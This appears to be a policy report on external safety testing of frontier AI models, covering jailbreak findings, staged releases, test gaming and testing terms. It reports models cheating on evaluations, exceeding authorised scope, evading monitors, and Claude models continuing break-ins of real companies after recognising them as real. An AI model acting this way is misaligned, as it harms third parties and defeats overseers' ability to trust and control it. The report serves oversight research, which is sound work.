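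OpenAI also recruited 16 specialists with relevant doctorates to attack ChatGPT Agent. Of their 110 attempts, 16 exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds, and VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's engineers made the fixes before launch.

CAISI found two security flaws in the same product. Its testers first thought attackers could not use them, but then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

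This repair, the fastest on record, resulted from red teaming that CAISI did after ChatGPT Agent was released. CAISI also had early access before the release, which helped it understand how the system worked.

Anthropic worked with both institutes on the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found weaknesses before and after deployment, some of which Anthropic patched individually. One universal jailbreak exposed a whole class of weakness, so the company restructured its safeguard architecture, the largest design change that any finding led to in the 2025 accounts.

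The evidence for all these repairs comes mostly from the companies. NIST has confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic made concrete security improvements as a result of CAISI's work, but it refers readers to the companies' posts for details, as does UK AISI.

In December 2025 the British government published one rough measure of whether the repairs together strengthened safeguards: how long UK AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase, although UK AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. Safeguards clearly improved while the institutes were attacking them, but developers were also working on safeguards by themselves, and the figure doesn't show how much each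 effort contributed.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's staged release

SecureBio and METR both tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, and both reported worrying results. On three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests, the model got the highest scores SecureBio had recorded. A helpful-only version also set a record on a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, though the method it found would be inconvenient for a real attacker. The planned launch version refused that task.

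METR couldn't put a reliable figure on the model's abilities, because the model broke the rules of the tests more than any other METR had evaluated. METR's usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. According to *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, the answer for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated the cheating:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure
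- 71 hours if METR threw out the affected data
- more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success

METR considered none of these figures robust. The model's time horizon would therefore have been a weak basis for a release decision, although the cheating was itself a reason for caution. OpenAI admitted in its system card that the model was too persistent and sometimes went beyond what the user intended.

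OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June to a limited set of trusted organisations. *Five Things*, drawing on a report in The Information, attributed the staggered release to the US government, which had security concerns, so it may not have been a response to the testers. Outside testing would still have affected the release if the officials relied on tests by CAISI, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

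SecureBio assessed the model's safeguards only after the limited release, when the first customers already had access. It found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, whereas the best models refuse over 90%. A staged release gives the developer time to act on such a result before everyone else gets access, but SecureBio did not report whether OpenAI changed anything.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

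Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off three days later. The US government had applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model or Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

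In its first statement, Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern (quoted in Willison, 2026). It later said the order had followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic did not think this was serious. It reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities when given the same requests, and that every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also raises more false alarms in ordinary programming work. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government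 lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The suspension was the most drastic consequence of any outside finding in the record, but the finding came from Amazon's examination of a model already on sale. The government replaced Anthropic's judgment of what risk was acceptable for release with its own. Without the government's power to restrict exports, Amazon's report would probably have led to the new classifier but not to a suspension.

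The dispute was also about how to rate jailbreaks, for which the industry had no common scale. Anthropic and its partners have since begun drafting one. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so a finding made after one release may lead to more testing before the next.

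### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra mainly on the basis of its own tests. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, a step above the "High" rating of its earlier models. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It said it would arrange testing by government agencies and safety organisations in future.

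On 1 September OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating. By then, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release. It also planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. The rating was based on benchmarks and on expert-led assessments in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI did not say whether those experts came from outside the company.

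Some of the delay had a different cause. In July, OpenAI agents had broken out of an internal evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks to make the training systems more secure. (UK AISI had trouble with its own testing that month, when models exceeded the scope of a cyber evaluation, as it told OpenAI.)

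UK AISI tested Astra before its public release on 3 September and found a problem with the model's behaviour more than its skill (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). In a simulation with the cyber classifiers off, Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra often asked for permission first, but it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment as approval. Even after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, Astra occasionally completed an attack. The main limitation, according to UK AISI, is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

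OpenAI's own evaluations suggested the opposite. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both sets of results can be right, since a model may behave well in one situation and badly in another, but OpenAI's tests missed a weakness that UK AISI had found.

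It is unclear what OpenAI did with the finding. The limits on cyber functions restrict what users can ask for, and OpenAI gave other reasons for them. The monitoring that stops Astra's unauthorised actions would be a more fitting response to UK AISI's result, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes it to OpenAI's experience of using the model internally. The security company Socket had discussed the finding publicly by 8 September in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, before UK AISI's own post of 28 September. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, but the change log doesn't link the warning to UK AISI.

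A developer may also release a model despite its own unwelcome findings, as OpenAI did with Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to, and the monitors had less incriminating reasoning to read than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 28 September Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an article on an Italian technology site, similarly attributed the decision to doubts about whether existing protections would be enough for future models.

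UK AISI had found this kind of behaviour in GPT-6 Astra weeks earlier. That finding may have led OpenAI to test the next version more thoroughly for the same fault, or to take the results more seriously, but the Hugging Face breach had already given the company reason to do both. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so holding back the version before it may have delayed the company by only a few weeks.

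UK AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, on a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The conditions favoured the model because the safeguards were off, no security staff were defending the network, and a configuration error gave it a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists these and several other limits.

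UK AISI published the results on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI responded that it had released the model with stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests and an extra security check for wider access, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. It did not say whether UK AISI's result had prompted these measures. The British authorities responded more visibly. The prime minister saw the findings before publication, and the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that their cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date.

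### Did the tests cause the changes?

| What followed | Model | Who found the problem | Was the model already released? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw fixed | Claude Opus 4, early version | Apollo Research, by May 2025 | No | Anthropic |
| Flaws fixed, one by redesign | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (filters) | CAISI and UK AISI, 2025 | For some findings | Anthropic |
| Flaws fixed | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (biological safeguards) | UK AISI, May to August 2025 | For some of the work | OpenAI |
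| Flaws fixed | ChatGPT Agent (security) | CAISI, 2025 | Yes | OpenAI |
| Access suspended, then flaw fixed | Claude Fable 5 | Amazon researchers, June 2026 | Yes | Anthropic |
| Release delayed and access restricted | GPT-6 Astra (hacking ability) | OpenAI, August 2026 | No | OpenAI |
| Model withheld | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 | No | The Wall Street Journal |
| No change traceable to the testers | GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio and METR, mid-2026 | For the safeguard result | SecureBio and *Five Things* |
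| No change traceable to the tester | GPT-6 Astra (unauthorised attacks) | UK AISI, before September 2026 | No | Help Net Security |
| No change traceable to the tester | GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI, before mid-November 2026 | No | TRT Haber |

A tester deserves credit for a repair only if the developer would otherwise have left the flaw in place. Suppose a tester reports twelve flaws, but the developer already knew about five and would have found another four before launch. The tester's contribution is then the remaining three flaws, plus the time saved on the four. Readers can't work out that contribution if the company publishes only the number of flaws reported.

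Companies may also have reasons to overstate or understate what outside testers contributed. Praising a government institute helps relations with the government, so a company may exaggerate the testers' role in a post about joint work. Anthropic may have given Apollo too little credit, because a company looks competent when it says it already knew about a problem. Both accounts may be accurate, but outsiders can't check them without the developers' dated lists of known flaws.

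Flaws that testers find after release are better evidence on this point. OpenAI had tested ChatGPT Agent itself and released it with the two flaws that CAISI later found, so it had evidently missed them or at least not fixed them. The same is true of the weaknesses that the two institutes found in Anthropic's filters after deployment. These cases show most clearly that the tester made a difference, but they are poor evidence for testing before release.

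The effect of a pre-release test depends a lot on how early the developer gets the findings. Apollo tested a version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic was still training. UK AISI began testing prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards about two months before ChatGPT Agent came out. In both cases the developer still had time to retrain a model or rebuild a filter. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 ended about two weeks before the release, which leaves time to build a new filter but hardly any to retrain the model. The developers that bring testers in early may also be the ones that most want to fix what they find, so early access may not be the only reason they make changes.

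Timing also makes it unfair to compare outside testing with in-house testing. A developer's own staff can examine a model throughout its training and stop work at any point. Outsiders often get a nearly finished version, after the company has dealt with the worst problems it knows about. So we should expect in-house tests to account for most delays and withdrawals, even if outside testers are just as skilled.

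The public cases are also a small sample. CAISI alone had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. UK AISI has published posts since early 2024, but only a handful are about its tests of a particular closed model. If a company dropped a model after a bad outside report, there would be no system card, and a confidentiality agreement could keep the tester silent. The public record therefore doesn't show whether any of CAISI's evaluations ended that way.

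Unpublished cases could also make outside testing look less effective if they were known, since a developer that ignores a finding has little reason to mention it. Ignored findings probably outnumber secret cancellations, because dropping a finished model is expensive and ignoring a report costs nothing at first.

### What developers do before the tester arrives

Developers can change their behaviour because they expect an outside test. In a hypothetical example, a developer knows of a weakness that would cost 10 to repair. If an outside tester found it, the developer would lose 50 through a late delay and bad publicity. With a 30% chance of that, the expected loss is 15, which is more than the repair cost, so the developer does better to repair the weakness first. The tester then finds nothing, and outsiders wrongly conclude that the test had no effect.

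If the tester has only a 10% chance of finding the weakness, the expected loss is 5 and the developer doesn't fix the weakness. So only a fairly sensitive test has this deterrent effect. A series of clean results could mean that testing works very well or that it has little effect.

Earlier outside tests certainly influence how developers examine later models. OpenAI used SecureBio's virology test in its own assessment of Astra. The model scored about 56%, well above the 31% that OpenAI takes as the mark of a strong human expert, and the result contributed to its "High" biological rating. OpenAI also checks that new models resist the jailbreaks found in its previous rounds of internal and external testing. A tester's work on one model can therefore affect the release of another a year later, an effect that a table of individual cases misses. These examples show that developers learn from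 testers, but not that they make repairs because they fear what a tester will find.

There is little evidence for that fear. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5, when it could expect outsiders to attack them. But it also needed strong safeguards to sell such a capable model to the public. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before the outside testing it had announced, and cited its own evaluations and the Hugging Face breach as reasons. Since June 2026, developers have also known that the government can force a model off the market within days of launch, which is probably a stronger incentive than criticism in a system card.

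The published cases support the claim that outside testing leads to repairs and, less often, to restrictions. Expecting a test may plausibly also make developers more careful, but nobody has shown this.

Developers could provide better evidence with little effort. Before opening a tester's report, a company could write down the flaws it already knew about, the safeguards it planned and its planned release date. Someone outside the company could keep this note and later compare it with what the company released. To measure the effect of expecting a test, the company would have to write the note before it knew whether anyone would test the model.

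## How can testing before release backfire?

Testing can leave people worse off than if nobody had run the test. A developer can publish its luckiest result, learn to pass the test without making the model safer, or check its own work less because somebody else is checking it. In 2026, models being tested broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the test.

### Publishing the luckiest result

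The best evidence on selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that tests the quality of models' answers rather than their hazards. Visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating, and the press and the industry follow the ranking closely.

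Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from about two million of these contests. They found that companies could privately enter many unreleased variants of a model, see how each scored, and make only the best one public. Between January and March 2025, they counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on Arena's image leaderboard, for a total of 43.

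Picking the highest of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Each score is the variant's true quality plus an error, because only so many people have voted. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest score beats the average by this much:

| Number of equally good variants | Expected lead of the best score |
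|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 27 | 2.00σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |

So a company with 27 equally good variants can expect its best one to score two standard deviations too high, by luck alone.

Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error $\sigma$ is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above the model's true level, enough to match a rival that is really 20 points better but entered only once.

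In its reply, Arena, which runs the leaderboard, rejected most of the criticism but did not dispute the count for Meta. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It put the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the boost disappears as new visitors vote. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between them was only noise. That is true, but a company that picks its highest score benefits from this noise.

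Arena had a stronger objection to the paper's largest number. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also simulates the gain, putting it at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena replied that the size of the gain depends on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. A gain of 10 or 20 points seems much more believable than a gain of 100.

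Arena also argued in its defence that testing several variants helps a company find its best model, which is good for users. This is true to the extent that the variants differ in quality. Only the part of the score that comes from luck is misleading, and fresh votes on the released model will correct it. Arena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

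Hazard testers seldom have such a steady supply of new data. Take the tester from the release example, with its sensitivity of 80% and false-alarm rate of 10%. If the developer submits one checkpoint of a hazardous model, it has a 20% chance of a clean result. If it submits five and the results are independent, the chance of at least one clean result is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%.$$

Suppose again that the hazard has a 10% probability before testing. A reader who sees one clean report and thinks it was the only test will put the probability at about 2%. If the developer ran five tests and would have published any clean one, the actual probability is about 7%. Checkpoints of the same model share most of their flaws, so the five results would not be fully independent and the gap between the two figures would be smaller.

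Testing several checkpoints is legitimate, and SecureBio disclosed that it had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. A tester who examined all five checkpoints would know about the alarms, but five testers who each examined one under a confidentiality agreement would not. Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score permanently and cap the number of private variants, for example at three. With a cap of three, luck alone would still raise the best score by 0.85σ on average, so publishing every score matters more.

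### Passing without getting safer

A developer that knows what is in a test can train its model to do well on it, which raises the score without necessarily reducing the hazard.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick jumped to second place on Arena in April 2025, and users were confused because they didn't find it that good. One possible explanation, according to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that was slightly different from the one users could get.

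Singh and colleagues tested how much such training could achieve by training three copies of a small language model, varying only the share of training examples taken from Arena contests. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam |
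|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge didn't improve. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions without human votes, so the result can't show what would happen on the leaderboard. Part of the gain may also have been real, because Arena's questions come from real people, and training on them may have made the model more useful to such people in ways that a knowledge exam doesn't measure.

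A model can score better on a test for hazards without becoming much safer. Suppose a model answers 40% of 1,000 possible requests for dangerous help, and a test contains 50 of those requests. The developer trains the model to refuse those 50, but the training doesn't carry over to the rest. The model now gives no dangerous answers on the test, but it still answers 38% of the full 1,000 requests.

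The score on those 50 requests would be the same whether or not the training carried over to other requests, so it can't show whether the repair is genuine. Anyone judging the repairs that developers make after outside tests faces this problem. OpenAI sensibly checks new models against old jailbreaks, but a model can pass that check and still be open to a slightly different jailbreak.

Testers can guard against this by keeping some requests private. In the example, a tester with another 50 requests that the developer had never seen would still get answers to about 40% of them. The gap between 0% on the original requests and 40% on the new ones would reveal the training.

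But private questions lose their value with use, because a tester usually has to send them to a model on the developer's own computers, where the developer can record them unless an agreement forbids it. On Arena, a developer that hosted its own model could collect every question visitors asked it, while one that used a third-party host could request only 20% of the data. Entering more variants also gave a developer more questions. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

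Private questions also help less if they resemble the old ones. Of the questions that Arena's visitors asked in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January, and about 9% if near-duplicates count too. A developer that knows the usual topics can write its own practice questions without seeing the real ones. Private items therefore catch a developer that has only drilled the published questions, but they can miss one that has trained on the whole category and left everything outside it alone. (A model may also behave well because it recognises a test, even if its developer never intended that.)

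A developer can even pass a checklist without further training. Suppose a service must refuse more than 90% of dangerous biology requests and more than 90% of dangerous hacking requests. One model refuses 100% of the biology requests and 85% of the hacking requests, and a second model does the reverse, so both fail. If the developer sends each request to one of the two at random, the service refuses 92.5% of each kind and passes. Neither model has improved, and someone who keeps asking will eventually reach the model that is weaker on that kind of request.

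*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026; not the Singh who studied Arena) shows when a regulator can prevent this kind of trick. In the paper's model, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence, and how much the licence lets it earn depends on the test evidence. The regulator wants every non-compliant developer to expect a loss and stay away, and every compliant one to expect a profit. The paper proves that rules achieving both exist if and only if the set of failing results is closed (a technical condition on its boundary) and convex. Convex means that any random mixture of failing models must also count as failing.

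Checklists usually don't meet that condition, because a blend of two models that fail different items can pass every item. The regulator can also forbid the blends, but this shuts out some compliant developers. It can instead replace the checklist with a weighted average of the scores. That seems a poor choice for serious hazards, because excellent protection against hacking could then make up for weak protection against biological misuse.

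The theorem assumes that developers know how their models will perform and care about expected profit. It also assumes that regulators can charge fees and grant licences, which today's voluntary testers can't do. The experiments used simulated providers and a program that classifies pictures of birds, so they show that the trick can work but not that AI companies use it.

### When somebody else is checking

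An outside test can also make the developer less careful. Suppose a developer's own checks find 70% of serious hazards, and an outside tester then finds half of the rest. Together they miss 15%. If the developer spends less on its own checks because it expects the tester, and those checks find only 40%, together they miss 30%, as much as the developer alone would have missed before. If it cuts its checks any further, the public is worse off than with no tester. However, expecting a test can also deter the developer from being careless, which would counteract this effect.

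*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a related problem. In the model, a generalist firm builds a general-purpose AI system and makes it safe up to some level. A specialist firm then adapts the system for a particular use and can make it safer. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the firms share the revenue.

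In their simplest example, the product ends up with a safety level of 0.50 if nobody regulates it. A regulator then requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to deliver at least 0.49. That looks harmless, since the firms already do better, but safety falls to 0.49. If the firms split the revenue equally, the model's formulas give these figures:

| | No rule | Specialist must reach 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
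| Safety added by the generalist | 0.25 | 0 |
| Safety added by the specialist | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Safety of the product | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Generalist's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 |

Without the rule, if the generalist invested nothing in safety, the specialist would still add only 0.25, the product would sell for half as much, and the generalist's profit would fall to 0.125. With the rule, the specialist has to make up the whole shortfall or leave the market, and it still earns just enough to stay. The generalist therefore stops investing in safety and lets the specialist pay for it.

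Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak rule backfires in this way whenever safety is the only attribute, costs are quadratic, both firms get a share of the revenue, and the rule applies only to the specialist. Such a rule can backfire only if it requires less safety than the firms would have reached without it. A rule for both firms can do much better. In the same example, requiring 0.5 from the generalist and 1 from the specialist doubles the product's safety, and both firms earn more than they did without any rule because each can rely on the other to do its part.

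This is a weaker argument against testing frontier models before release than the paper's title might suggest. Outside testers mostly examine the generalist's model, and in a numerical example with three specialists, a rule for the generalist alone slightly improved safety in all three uses. The backfiring result would better fit a regulator that tested only the products other companies build on such models, such as medical software. The paper's model also assumes a compulsory minimum with strict penalties, while a developer can refuse a voluntary test. The lesson for testing is that a low pass mark can become a target for firms that would otherwise have aimed higher.

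Customers may also test less. A hospital that would have tried a model on its own cases might skip this after reading that a government institute had tested it, even if the institute only looked at hacking. The press called METR's limited pilot with GPT-4 an audit, so the public can read too much into a test. Showing that customers check less as a result would require separate evidence.

### Harm during the test

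Testers often measure hacking ability with a model's safeguards off, which is safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during testing. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and found break-ins by Claude in six of them. All six runs took place in test environments run by the security lab Irregular. The machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, but Claude had been told in its instructions that it had none.

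- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked the same company in four runs. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.
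- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-ins. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

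In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. Its own testing before release had not shown that the problem was this severe.

Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*, reported that one of Meta's models had hacked another company during a test by Irregular, again with unintended internet access. Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and that there were no open issues. It declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents,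 won't say if there were more*, which also lists OpenAI among the developers whose models were involved. Irregular published a postmortem on 14 August, but it did not include a total number of incidents, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

The public count of these hacks is therefore a minimum. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, says in Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them." The same few testers work for most large developers, so a fault at one can affect several developers' tests.

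UK AISI, like Irregular, had trouble with a test. On 4 August, it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the test. In that case, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Its own tests resumed fairly soon, but external tests of unreleased models stopped for several weeks, according to Reuters. By 31 August the external tests were running again, under conditions set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers must now keep the model off the internet by default and confirm this before every evaluation. They must also tell the model which targets are allowed and monitor it live so they can end a run that goes out of bounds. Anthropic admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked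 evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

The accidents harmed organisations that had never agreed to take part. Because of them, outsiders also couldn't run hacking tests on Anthropic's unreleased models for several weeks, just when those models had shown they could attack real companies.

There is still a case for running the tests. The accidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. The accidents also revealed behaviour that planned tests had missed. Anthropic has since built a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But developers run these tests many thousands of times, so even a small chance of an accident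 per run adds up. Testers therefore need containment strong enough to hold the models they test, which they lacked in these cases.

In these cases, harm during a test is the only one of the four problems documented as causing real damage when AI was tested for hazards. Chatbot Arena provides good evidence of selective reporting and also of training to the test, though the size of the latter effect is less certain. Chatbot Arena tests quality, so applying these findings to hazard tests is an inference, although reporting only the best of several results skews both kinds of test in the same way. The claim that weak tests make developers or customers less careful rests on mathematical models.

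## Who sets the terms of a test, and do the terms change the findings?

The terms of a test include its length, the version of the model that testers get, who pays them, what they may publish, and containment rules such as those Anthropic introduced in August 2026. The developer sets most of these terms because it owns the model and can turn testers away. Companies "have all the bargaining power", the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR, and testers can only choose which terms to accept.

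Testers have tried to set minimum conditions for independent evaluations through AEF-1, a voluntary standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Testers who adopt it commit to getting enough access for the question they are studying, keeping control of their methods and analysis, and disclosing conflicts of interest. But the standard binds only the testers who adopt it, so a developer that offers less than it requires can look for another tester or forgo independent evaluation.

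### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then got only four days, as it disclosed under the AEF-1 standard. According to AEF-1, testers often need at least 20 business days to assess a substantially new system.

Other tests have been almost as short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects testing times published up to April 2026, mostly from system cards and testers' reports. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The table adds Astra to miclchen's list.

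| Model | Tester | Time with the model before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
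| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | SecureBio | 4 business days |

Only the GPT-5 test could have met the 20-day mark. METR got its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the release, but its work took three weeks and its access may have ended early. Many companies and testers don't publish a duration, so the tests in the table may not be typical.

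A short testing period limits what testers can look for. In one to three weeks, they can run the tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat the ones that failed (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

An invented example shows how much the length of a test could matter. Suppose a tester has an 8% chance each business day of finding a certain hazard if it is present. The chance of having found it is 28% after four days and 81% after 20, which is close to the sensitivity in the release example. If the hazard had a 10% probability beforehand and the false-alarm rate is 10%, a clean result lowers that probability to about 8% after four days and about 2% after 20. The example assumes a constant rate of discovery, but real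 testers tend to find the easy problems first, so a short test would be better at finding obvious hazards than these figures suggest, and worse at finding subtle ones.

Apollo Research got its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It declined to give any formal assessment because it would have needed a lot of time to develop the right experiments. UK AISI had three working days with the model, although even its lightest round of tests normally takes one to two weeks.

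Lack of time can also lower the quality of the analysis. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they gave much of the work to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output of the agents they used was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

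Developers have a reasonable objection to long tests. A model may change so much in 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the one that goes on sale, and waiting for the final version would delay the release. Testers could partly solve this by starting with an early checkpoint and repeating the most important tests on the final one. Most of the work would then happen during training, although the developer's staff would have to support the testers for longer.

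### What each level of access can reveal

More time is of limited use if testers can only type questions and read answers. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each including everything in the one before it.

| Level | What testers can do | Hazards they are less likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Question several checkpoints and a helpful-only version, read the model's reasoning, switch filters off | Abilities hidden by refusals or filters, obvious jailbreaks |
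| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune the model on their own data, see the odds it gives to each possible next word, see how the filters respond | Abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out, rare answers, gaps in the filters |
| AL3 (white-box) | Inspect and alter the model's internal workings, examine the filters separately, read full internal test reports | Deliberate underperformance, behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off |

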